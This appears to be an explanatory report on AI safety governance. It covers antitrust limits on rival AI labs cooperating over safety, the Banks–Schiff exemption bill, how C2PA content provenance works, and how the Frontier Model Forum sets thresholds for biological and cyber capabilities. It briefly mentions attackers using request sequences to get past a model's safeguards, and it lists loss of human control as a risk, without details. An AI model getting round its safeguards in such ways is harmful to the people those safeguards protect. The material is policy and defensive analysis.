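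A closed group can instead file as a joint venture, which does protect the participating companies, and many consortia do. The venture's work must consist of activities such as research, testing, production and the exchange of research information. The protection does not cover agreements on prices or most restrictions on members' separate research. A joint laboratory for testing models could qualify, but a promise by each member to stop training its own models almost certainly could not.

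The Justice Department publishes these notices in the Federal Register, listing the participants and the group's objectives. MLCommons, the consortium that grades chatbots, has filed them. Before relying on the lower damages as a member of the FMF or C2PA, a company should look for a notice under that group's name and, for C2PA, also under the name of its host, the Joint Development Foundation. It should also check that the notice covers the group's current work and lists its current members.

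The NCRPA rarely suits urgent cooperation on AI safety, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, because researchers who need to warn a rival have no formal contract to report to the government. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, which state whether officials would object to a plan. Those procedures often take months, so they suit a new consortium's charter much better than a newly discovered vulnerability.

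### The European conditions

A consortium with members or customers in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits outweigh the harm and customers share in them. In its Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, the European Commission describes standard-setting agreements that normally fall outside the prohibition. They meet four conditions:

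- All competitors in the markets that the standard affects can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent, so outsiders can follow upcoming, current and finished work.
- No company has to comply with the standard.
- Anyone can obtain access to the standard, including the patents needed to use it, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

C2PA's royalty-free licence goes further than the last condition requires. The FMF fails the first because it restricts membership, although its guidance is voluntary and free to read. Failing a condition does not make an agreement unlawful, but the members must then assess its actual effects on competition. The Commission accepts that a closed drafting group can do less harm if it consults outsiders during its work.

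The Commission takes a much harsher view of members who use a standard to exclude competitors. Its guidelines give the example of a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that don't meet it. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. An American exemption would not protect an agreement that affected competition in Europe.

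### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Amodei brought these rules to public attention on 12 September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety work could keep up. He wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. In the passages that Holland & Knight quotes, he accepted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

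How narrow Amodei's request was depends on what the labs would discuss. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described it as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such discussions are usually the first step towards agreeing on limits, and courts treat agreements to limit output most harshly.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, took a different position on 15 September, saying the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). He pointed to airlines, which compete for passengers but help one another prevent accidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, said the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow down.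 Lehane and Amodei could both have been right about the law, since they were describing different kinds of cooperation.

On the same day, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation would create barriers to entry, and the exemption would let the companies protected by them stop competing with each other. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

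Some critics of the waiver argued that the companies already had all the freedom they needed. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. In a post that Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could set its pace without a "cartel". He added that fear of product liability already gave them a selfish reason for caution.

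Felstead had anticipated the obvious reply in June. If one company stops and the others continue, the pause mostly changes who is ahead, and the least careful developer may end up in the lead. Sacks's answer works best if the two leaders are well ahead of everyone else, which is debatable, and if each trusts the other to slow down without a promise, which is a lot to ask of competitors.

Former officials from the other party shared some of the scepticism. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these statements, notes that the officials were more comfortable with companies sharing information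 about threats than with companies coordinating how fast they develop AI.

Smaller competitors objected to who would be included. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao called the industry's request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

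The companies' best evidence of a legal obstacle concerns a narrower problem. Developers want to stop foreign competitors from distilling their models, which means training cheaper models on their answers. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. According to an article in Just Security, they had not discussed how to counter it. The article's writers had developed their own legislative proposal and advised a bill's sponsors, and company lawyers' fears do not prove that the conduct is illegal. Still, the testimony is evidence that legal uncertainty discourages companies from discussing the problem.

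The US Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened a joint public inquiry on replacement guidelines in 2026, and several organisations, including RAND, asked them to address AI security. In April the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff monitored information sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

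By 17 September the Justice Department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. In the existing guidance, issued in 2014, the department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and said that none had asked for one (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October AI companies had reportedly approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

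New guidance would help with warnings about threats, but the agencies can make promises only about their own enforcement. A customer or a state could still sue, though a judge might find the guidance persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone, so the waiver Amodei wanted the government to "issue" would give full protection only if Congress passed a statute.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

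Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill for such a statute on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the House version. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but its text covers much more.

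The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. One would let companies exchange information or assistance about listed AI security risks, and the other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include theft or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers.

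Under the bill, three developers who discovered that their unreleased models all gave useful help with a biological weapon could agree to hold them back for two months. They would first have to write to the head of the antitrust division, describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need approval or have to wait before starting. If a customer sued, the developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement serving any other purpose. If they had also used the two months to coordinate their launch dates, they could lose the exemption and face triple damages. The Justice Department could seek an injunction if the developers failed to prove their case, or if the department showed that the delay was likely to make AI security risks worse overall.

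These conditions are demanding, but the drafting leaves two gaps. First, the exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the exemption for coordinated limits has no such list. The second exemption also refers to limiting "artificial intelligence" without confining it to the participants' own models, so companies could argue that it covers a joint refusal to host someone else's model, provided they acted only for security. Second, the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so an excluded competitor might not learn that an agreement existed.

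The bill's supporters include Google and several technology associations, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent, where the 2014 guidance left enough doubt that in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for sharing threat information. That precedent supports the first half of the bill, but the second half would be new because the 2015 law did not let competitors agree to hold back their products.

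The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*). Its supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in 2026. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Banks–Schiff text had been included. Neither report shows that the exemption will survive into the final law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still pressing for additions to the defence bill in November. If S. 5105 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

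### Five proposals, from safest to riskiest

Suppose a group of leading AI companies is considering five agreements and Congress has passed no antitrust exemption. A lawyer would treat the five very differently, even if the companies listed them all under "safety" on the same agenda.

A common file format for recording how a picture was made is the safest thing for rivals to agree on. It lets products from different companies work together, and each company still decides what to sell and at what price. The main dangers are an undisclosed patent and a technical choice that needlessly shuts out a rival's product. Publishing the format, licensing it without royalties and leaving companies free to use other formats removes most of the risk.

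Rival companies could also agree on a shared severity scale for AI failures. Cybersecurity companies have scored software flaws on a common scale for years, which helps customers decide what to repair first. An AI scale might run from a harmless error to a failure that endangers many lives. Defining its levels takes more judgement than defining a file format, so members could set them to make their own failures look minor and a rival's look serious. Involving outside experts and publishing the method would help prevent this. The legal risk rises sharply if members also agree that nobody may release a model above level three, because that agreement limits output.

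Exchanging incident reports is usually lawful too, but it needs more care. If one developer tells the others that attackers used a certain sequence of requests to get past its safeguards, that resembles the threat sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014. A careless report might also reveal an unreleased model's capabilities, its launch date and the customers waiting for it. Competitors could use those details to coordinate without making an explicit promise. Members can reduce this risk by using a template with no commercial fields and sending reports through an independent party. They should also limit access to safety staff and let each company decide separately how to respond.

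A safety minimum that cloud providers enforce against non-members is much more dangerous. Developers of large models need enormous amounts of computing power, and three FMF members, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest cloud providers. If they jointly refused to host any developer that failed the group's standard, they could drive a competitor out of the market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to sue after gas companies refused to supply gas for a burner their association had not approved. Since 1985 the Court has usually reserved per se treatment of such boycotts for groups with market power or control of something competitors need, and cloud computing fits that description well.

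The companies might persuade a court to use the rule of reason if the standard were open, objective and necessary, and if a rejected developer could appeal to someone independent. Each cloud provider would be much safer setting its own terms without consulting the others. It could even choose the same published standard as its rivals, provided it made the choice alone.

An agreement to slow training carries the most legal risk, because restriction is its whole purpose. Courts ordinarily condemn naked limits on output without hearing the justification. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and highest if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between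 each company and a common auditor are somewhat easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The companies could fund joint safety research while each keeps control of its own timetable. Holland & Knight considers this very different from slowing down together. The companies could also ask for a law. Felstead notes that if Congress ordered every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, a company that obeyed would not be part of a conspiracy. In his second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei asked for legislation that included a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

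## How the C2PA media provenance standard is written and how it works

C2PA's specification is an agreement on a common file format, which is the easiest thing for rival companies to agree on lawfully. It sets out how a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes a Content Credential, and how another company's software checks it. The check can show which product signed a file and whether anyone has changed the file since, but not whether a caption is true or the scene in front of the camera was real.

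### The parts of a manifest

C2PA's technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. Each manifest contains assertions, a claim and a digital signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as the camera model, where the picture was taken or how it was edited. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard types of assertion and lets companies add their own. An ordinary manifest needs at least two assertions, one recording actions such as "created" or "edited" and one linking the manifest to the file's content.

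The link is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a program calculates from the file. Identical files produce the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a different one. C2PA calls this link a hard binding.

A C2PA manifest contains a hash of the file it describes, but in a JPEG the manifest is stored inside that file, so adding it would change the hash. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) avoids this by leaving the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. The signature protects the manifest instead, but not any blank padding around it. C2PA therefore prefers a single excluded stretch of the file, and the signing program must make sure that changes there cannot alter how other software reads the picture.

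The claim holds a hash of each assertion, and the signing program uses a private key to calculate the signature from the claim. If a forger edits the location in a signed photograph, the location's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If he also corrects the claim, the signature fails, and he cannot make a new one without the camera's private key. He can still replace the manifest with his own, but it will carry his own certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches for the holder of a signing key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to identify websites.

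Since version 2.0, the claim has also separated "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which the signing program received from elsewhere. For example, a caption that a photographer typed is a gathered assertion. The camera's signature shows that nobody has changed the caption, but the camera maker takes no responsibility for its accuracy. The same goes for a location in the photograph's ordinary metadata, unless the signer puts it in a created assertion.

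### What a checking tool reports

C2PA defines three results for a manifest, each of which includes the one before it:

- Well-formed: the manifest follows the format's rules.
- Valid: the signature matches, the certificate was in force at the time of signing, and the issuer has not revoked it.
- Trusted: the certificate also comes from an issuer on a trust list that the tool accepts.

The tool separately recalculates the file's hash to check whether the content still matches the manifest. The distinction between valid and trusted matters because anyone can issue a certificate and use it to sign a forged picture. A tool would correctly report that the forgery's manifest was intact, but warn that the signer was not on its trust list.

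C2PA's guide for organisations, *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), reduces the validation results to "valid", "trusted" and "no Content Credentials found". Users may also add certificates they trust personally, much as they would add people to an address book. A newspaper could do this for a regular contributor whose certificate comes from an issuer that C2PA has not approved.

C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether a file's history is good or bad, so the tools check only the history's form, its integrity and its link to the file. As TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* points out, a check does not prove that every assertion is accurate or that nothing happened before the first signature. It also does not prove that the signer deserves trust.

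### One photograph from camera to website

For example, a press photographer might photograph a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes assertions about itself, the location and the act of taking the picture, adds a thumbnail and the picture's hash, signs the claim and puts the manifest into the JPEG file. Anyone with the file can then verify that the holder of the camera's key signed exactly this picture.

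C2PA credentials cannot establish that a photographed street flooded. The photographer might have pointed the camera at a large screen showing an AI-generated flood, and the camera would have signed that picture too. C2PA has an assertion for depth maps, which could help expose a flat screen, but it is optional. The recorded location is only as accurate as the camera's satellite reading.

The time is often the weakest part of a C2PA record. A camera can record the time from its own clock, but a trusted time-stamp has to come from an outside service, which signs a record that the signature existed at a certain moment. A camera without an internet connection cannot request one. Camera Bits, which makes Photo Mechanic, a program for press photographers, wrote that most cameras that sign photographs with C2PA lack time-stamps, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers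 Proof of Authorship* (2026).

Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A newsroom can add a time-stamp later, before the certificate expires, but it will prove only that the picture existed when the time-stamp was added. Canon designed its newsroom system to address this problem with certificates and trusted time-stamps. Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms* reported that Canon planned to launch the system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, at first for two camera models. Canon says that tests with Reuters produced the provenance data reliably.

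Next, a picture editor opens the photograph, crops it and brightens the sky. Her program exports a new file with a second manifest, which lists her edits and contains a hash of the new picture. The new file also keeps the camera's manifest, and the second manifest refers to the original photograph as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for earlier material that went into a file. C2PA classes the original as a "parent" ingredient, a clip inside a longer video as a "component", and a prompt given to an AI model as an "input".

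The reader of the edited file can still check the camera's signature on its claim, but cannot recalculate the camera's hash because the original pixels are no longer there. The editing program checked the original when the editor opened it and recorded the result. Unless the newspaper also supplies the original, the reader depends on the editing program for the link between the two pictures. The preview image helps a little, since it shows roughly what the camera saw.

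The edit list might also be incomplete. Version 2.3 of C2PA recommends, but does not require, that programs declare whether they have listed every action. If the editor had used software that ignored C2PA and kept the old manifest, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail, even if she had only lightened a shadow. Signing is harder to fit into programs like Photo Mechanic. Photoshop holds a picture until the user exports it, which is a natural time to sign, but a program for adding captions to thousands of files has no such point, as Camera Bits' founder has explained.

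Finally, the newspaper uploads the picture to a website that shrinks it and strips its metadata to save space. A check of the uploaded file then returns "no Content Credentials found". A reader cannot tell this picture from one that never had a manifest, or from an AI image whose maker removed the label. The newspaper's copy still contains all the earlier proof.

Websites routinely strip metadata from images. Fastly, which delivers images for other companies' sites, does so by default. Fastly's *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* describes an alternative in which the company's service keeps the manifest, resizes the picture and signs a new manifest recording the change. Each company that handles the picture on its way to the reader would have to do something similar.

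### Who drafts the specification

C2PA's Technical Working Group, which is open to every member, writes the specification. Smaller task forces handle subjects such as live video, audio, AI, user experience, and threats and harms, and each has two co-chairs who report to the working group. Members debate drafts in video calls, on Slack and on GitHub, and they decide by consensus. C2PA compares this process with those of ISO and the World Wide Web Consortium. Its description of the process doesn't include a duty to answer objections in writing, which ANSI imposes on American committees.

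Outsiders mostly see the standard as a public draft. C2PA released its first draft for comment in September 2021 and published version 1.0 in January 2022. C2PA (2024) told the World Wide Web Consortium that version 2.1 was in public review in August 2024, and it published that version the next month. Comments can change the documents. When version 2.2 appeared, Rosenthol (2025), who works for Adobe, said that C2PA had completely rewritten its introductory explainer in response to feedback.

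Anyone, including non-members, can submit a watermarking or fingerprinting method to C2PA's public list, and the working group then checks the entry. As of September 2025, C2PA had not commissioned an independent review of the specification. It pointed instead to published reviews by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and by the US National Security Agency with allied agencies.

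### From version 1.0 to version 2.4

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2021 | First full specification |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | September and October 2022 | Random data in hashes; endorsements; more photograph formats |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Ways to mark part of a file; more image, audio and video formats |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Office documents, e-books and fonts |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | C2PA trust list; no more statements about named people |
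| 2.1 | September 2024 | Definitions of well-formed, valid and trusted; security fixes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Rules for recovering lost manifests; time-stamps added after signing |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | Live video and plain text |
| 2.4 | By July 2026 | AI disclosure assertion |

In July 2026, C2PA listed version 2.4 of its standard as current. The AI disclosure assertion records which model produced something, its scientific field and how much human oversight there was, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). Google's source code file *ai disclosure assertion.proto* links this assertion to version 2.4. A separate field records whether a camera captured the file, a person edited it or a model generated it.

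Marking parts of a file has become more useful as AI editing has spread. An opponent of the newspaper could take the genuine flood photograph, change a few leaves with an AI tool and circulate the result. The new file would correctly carry an AI label, and some people would dismiss the flood as fake. If the label also marks which part AI changed, and the website shows more than an "AI" badge, a careful reader can see that the water is original.

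When C2PA retires a feature, new programs must stop writing it, but checking tools should still read it so that old files stay readable. A tool needs to support only one version, though, and may skip parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise. Two tools that follow the standard can therefore show different amounts of detail for the same photograph. Since version 2.3, a program can state which version it followed, which helps developers trace such differences.

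Version 2.1 addressed a more serious problem, security vulnerabilities. C2PA said it had dealt with all those that had been publicly disclosed. The new version set out detailed checks for every standard assertion and required tools to validate ingredients, so a program could no longer include an earlier file's history without checking it.

### Why personal identity moved elsewhere

Version 1.3 let people involved in making a picture attach digital identity credentials, so a manifest could name the photographer as well as the camera. Version 2.0 removed these credentials, the fields identifying people, and endorsements. C2PA described the change as philosophical and designed its new trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software.

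C2PA doesn't explain the change further in its version history, but there is a practical argument for it. A camera maker can test its own cameras and protect their keys. To vouch for photographers' names, it would have to check identity documents for freelancers all over the world. It would also hold a list of their names, which a hostile government might want.

The separate Creator Assertions Working Group took up the part that C2PA had dropped. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), an April draft, lets someone prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file. The assertion fits inside an ordinary C2PA manifest, so the flood photograph could carry both the camera's signature and the photographer's own proof that she took it. In March, the group had approved Creator Assertions' *Metadata Assertion* (2024), which accepts any metadata field, whereas C2PA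 limits its own version to a fixed set.

The split lets photographers choose whether to name themselves, but it makes verification somewhat less convenient for readers. A newspaper reader usually cares more about the newspaper's name than the camera maker's, but to see the newspaper's name as a verified identity, she needs a tool that also understands the other group's assertions.

Version 2.0 also removed an assertion that let creators state whether others could use their work to train AI. Two years later, an EU consultation still referred to "C2PA TDM (text and data mining) Assertions", and in January 2026 C2PA had to explain that its specification contained no such assertions.

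### Durable credentials and watermarks

Websites often remove manifests, so C2PA lets companies add a way to recover them. A durable Content Credential has a copy in an online store, called a manifest repository, and a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to that copy. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels that carries a short identifying number. A program calculates a fingerprint from the picture's visual features without changing the picture, much as a music app recognises a song from a few seconds of sound.

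If the flood photograph had a watermark, a checking tool could read the number from the shrunken copy on the website and use it to fetch the stored manifest, which would give the reader the photograph's history. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes this process. The original hash would still not match because the website changed the file, so the tool could not use it to rule out small alterations.

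Fingerprints are less certain because they find near matches, and two pictures from the same spot might look alike. C2PA advises tools to show a person any manifest found this way so that the person can judge whether it belongs to the picture. Watermarks hold little data, and attackers can sometimes remove them or copy them into another picture. If someone copied the photographer's watermark into a fake, a tool might attach her genuine history to the fake. C2PA allows programs to use watermarks and fingerprints to match a picture with its manifest but forbids using them in place of the exact hash.

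Google's SynthID is a watermark that works without a manifest. Google's generators add an invisible pattern to an image as they make it, and a detector looks for the pattern later. The pattern can survive resizing and compression that would destroy a manifest, so it has a clear advantage for the narrow task of recognising Google's own AI images on social media.

SynthID is much less useful for the flood photograph. A press photographer wants to show that a camera took her picture and what her editor did to it, and a mark for AI output can't do that. A picture without SynthID isn't necessarily real either, because it might come from another company's generator. Checking for SynthID also depends on a detector that Google controls, while any company can build a C2PA checker from the published specification.

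Companies can use C2PA manifests and watermarks together. In late 2025 Google began adding C2PA manifests to images from its Nano Banana Pro generator, which also carry SynthID watermarks. Version 2.3 of the standard introduced more precise ways for a manifest to record watermarking, and in July 2026 C2PA told organisations that no single technique was enough and recommended combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Tools still need a reliable way to find the right manifest repository. C2PA doesn't run a central one, and in 2025 its members were still testing ways for tools to discover which service to query.

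### The privacy objection

C2PA describes Content Credentials as opt-in. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, question how free that choice is, because the absence of C2PA data can make people trust a file less. If editors begin to doubt every picture without a manifest, a photographer who omits hers to protect herself loses credibility.

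C2PA's 2026 guidance tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This is sensible for a newsroom that expected a signed file from its own staff, but it is a poor test for the public because ordinary websites strip manifests from authentic pictures and most cameras and phones never write them.

The manifest can also reveal more than its owner expects. The flood photograph's manifest may include the exact location of the photographer's home street. If her editor blurs a child's face, the preview image in the camera's earlier manifest may still show the face. An AI image's manifest can record the prompt and reference pictures, which might include a private photograph or a client's unannounced product.

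C2PA's main technical answer is redaction, which lets a program that uses a signed file as an ingredient delete an assertion from the earlier manifest, such as the location or the preview, without invalidating the rest. The new manifest must record the deletion. Programs may not redact the list of actions or the hash, since a forger could otherwise hide an edit or detach the history from the picture.

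After an assertion is redacted, the earlier claim still contains its hash, so someone could recover a deleted location by hashing likely addresses until one matched. C2PA lets programs prevent this by adding 16 or 32 bytes of random data to the assertion before hashing, as long as they delete the random data too. Readers can still see what type of information is missing, and redaction doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

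Redaction also depends on the product. Version 2.0 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification assured creators and publishers that they always had control over the provenance data in their files. By version 2.3, C2PA only strongly encouraged companies to offer control over whether certain data was included. The newer wording is more realistic because C2PA doesn't design the products, but it also means that a phone maker could record locations by default, offer no way to turn this off, and still follow the specification on this point.

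C2PA has tried to anticipate such harms. Its design goals include avoiding threats to human rights and disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups, and it publishes its modelling of threats and harms separately from the specification. Version 2.0 also removed personal identity, so an ordinary manifest reveals less. In its 2025 answers to critics, C2PA noted that web links inside files could be used to track readers, so it recommends but doesn't require that tools follow them. A tool can also read a watermark on the user's device and send only the number it contains to a repository, without uploading the picture.

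The repository's operator still learns that somebody looked up that number. C2PA leaves privacy policies to the operators, including how they manage the manifests they hold. Durable credentials therefore weaken a photographer's simplest protection, which is to strip the metadata before publishing. If her software has added a watermark and stored a copy of the manifest, a search may still reveal her location unless she can persuade the operator to delete the copy.

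## How the Frontier Model Forum writes safety practices

If a programmer builds a C2PA signing tool incorrectly, she soon finds out because other companies' checking tools reject her files. A developer that tests an AI model badly for dangerous abilities gets no such warning. The model still works, customers still buy it, and if nobody misuses it, the poor test looks as good as a careful one.

There is also no agreed unit for measuring danger. Researchers can count how many hacking exercises a model completes, but nobody knows how many correspond to a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious attack. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) therefore bases its documents on what its members' experts can agree on. Their agreement is some evidence that a practice is sound, since few people have run more of these tests. But companies find it easiest to agree on what they already do, so readers have to distinguish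 the FMF's advice from its descriptions of members' current practice.

### From expert meetings to technical reports

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has five workstreams, on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. A frontier AI framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what safeguards follow. Experts from the member companies, sometimes joined by outsiders, compare how they handle a problem. The FMF describes what their approaches have in common in an issue brief and may later publish a longer technical report on the subject.

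By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles, which suggests that they are not settled standards.

The work on thresholds went through each of these stages. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the types of threshold proposed, and the Frontier Model Forum drew on experts inside and outside its membership to write it. A developer could base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could set a maximum probability of serious harm, which is what the public cares about, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. It could also base the threshold on how much the model would help cause a particular disaster, though realistic scenarios are hard to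 write.

Most members instead chose capability thresholds, which name a dangerous ability. The FMF regards them as a compromise, because an ability is easier to test than a probability and closer to the actual danger than computing power. It applied capability thresholds to biology in May 2025 and published a general technical report on thresholds that June. In February 2026 it published a report on cyberattacks, the first in its technical series to cover a single kind of risk.

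### The biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) came out of discussions among member companies, academics and government participants. It identifies one threshold that all six members' frameworks share, with small variations. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The FMF calls this "non-expert uplift", where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the AI.

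The FMF printed its members' thresholds as they stood in May 2025. Several members had more than one threshold, and the table compares the wording closest to the shared one.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the company compares it with | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" that makes success reliable |
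| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources as of 2023 | Help that "significantly" assists them |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | None named | Help that "significantly" assists, with a substantial increase in ability |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work |
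| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill | None named | "Meaningful uplift" |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |

The six companies do agree, since five describe the attacker as having limited skill and Google DeepMind describes the attacker as having limited resources. But the comparisons in the third column could lead two companies to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices could complete a difficult laboratory procedure with what was online in 2023, 30 can with the AI tools on sale today, and 35 can with a new model. Compared with 2023, the new model more than triples the number who succeed. Compared with today's tools, it adds five people in 100, which a company might reasonably call insignificant.

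The FMF describes a trade-off between a moving baseline and a fixed one. If each release raises the baseline, a series of small steps can hide a large and dangerous increase. A fixed baseline avoids this but fits less well every year as the world changes. The FMF didn't choose between them, and a month later its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) still called the matter an open question that common industry practice might help to resolve.

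The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) advises developers to base their decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single test will rarely be enough. It says they should look for five abilities in particular: reasoning about biological threats at an expert level, helping to obtain materials, helping with design, helping with release, and doing biological research independently. For each ability, developers should assess whether the model does significantly better than the other resources people have. The FMF also recommends different methods for different questions. Biosafety experts can test whether a model produces dangerous ideas, but finding out whether it helps novices requires an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without.

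The FMF also advises developers to treat the threshold as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Crossing it doesn't prove that a novice could carry out an attack, because they would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, which a chatbot doesn't supply.

Each firm must still decide what "significant" means and how much evidence is enough. The FMF acknowledges that this makes companies' results hard to compare and suggests that members agree on a definition in future. It found full agreement only on thresholds for helping attackers with little skill. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for helping trained scientists or state programmes, which may be fewer but are much better able to use the help.

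By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was concerned that testing one model at a time could miss part of the danger. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that plan work and operate specialised biological software. Together, the agent and the software may have abilities that do not appear when a developer tests them separately. A company could therefore follow the 2025 advice carefully, find no significant uplift, and be wrong once users connect the model to other tools. The FMF calls its findings on these combined abilities preliminary.

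### The report on cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is much more detailed, at 28 pages. Its most useful advice concerns threat modelling. A developer describes a possible attacker, the target and each step of the attack, then works out where such attackers usually fail. Suppose criminals can often get into one computer at a hospital but rarely know how to reach the rest of its network. An AI model that only helps them get into the first computer adds little risk, so the developer should focus its testing on whether the model helps them reach the rest. The FMF also asks developers to write down their assumptions and to revise the threat model as real attackers change their methods.

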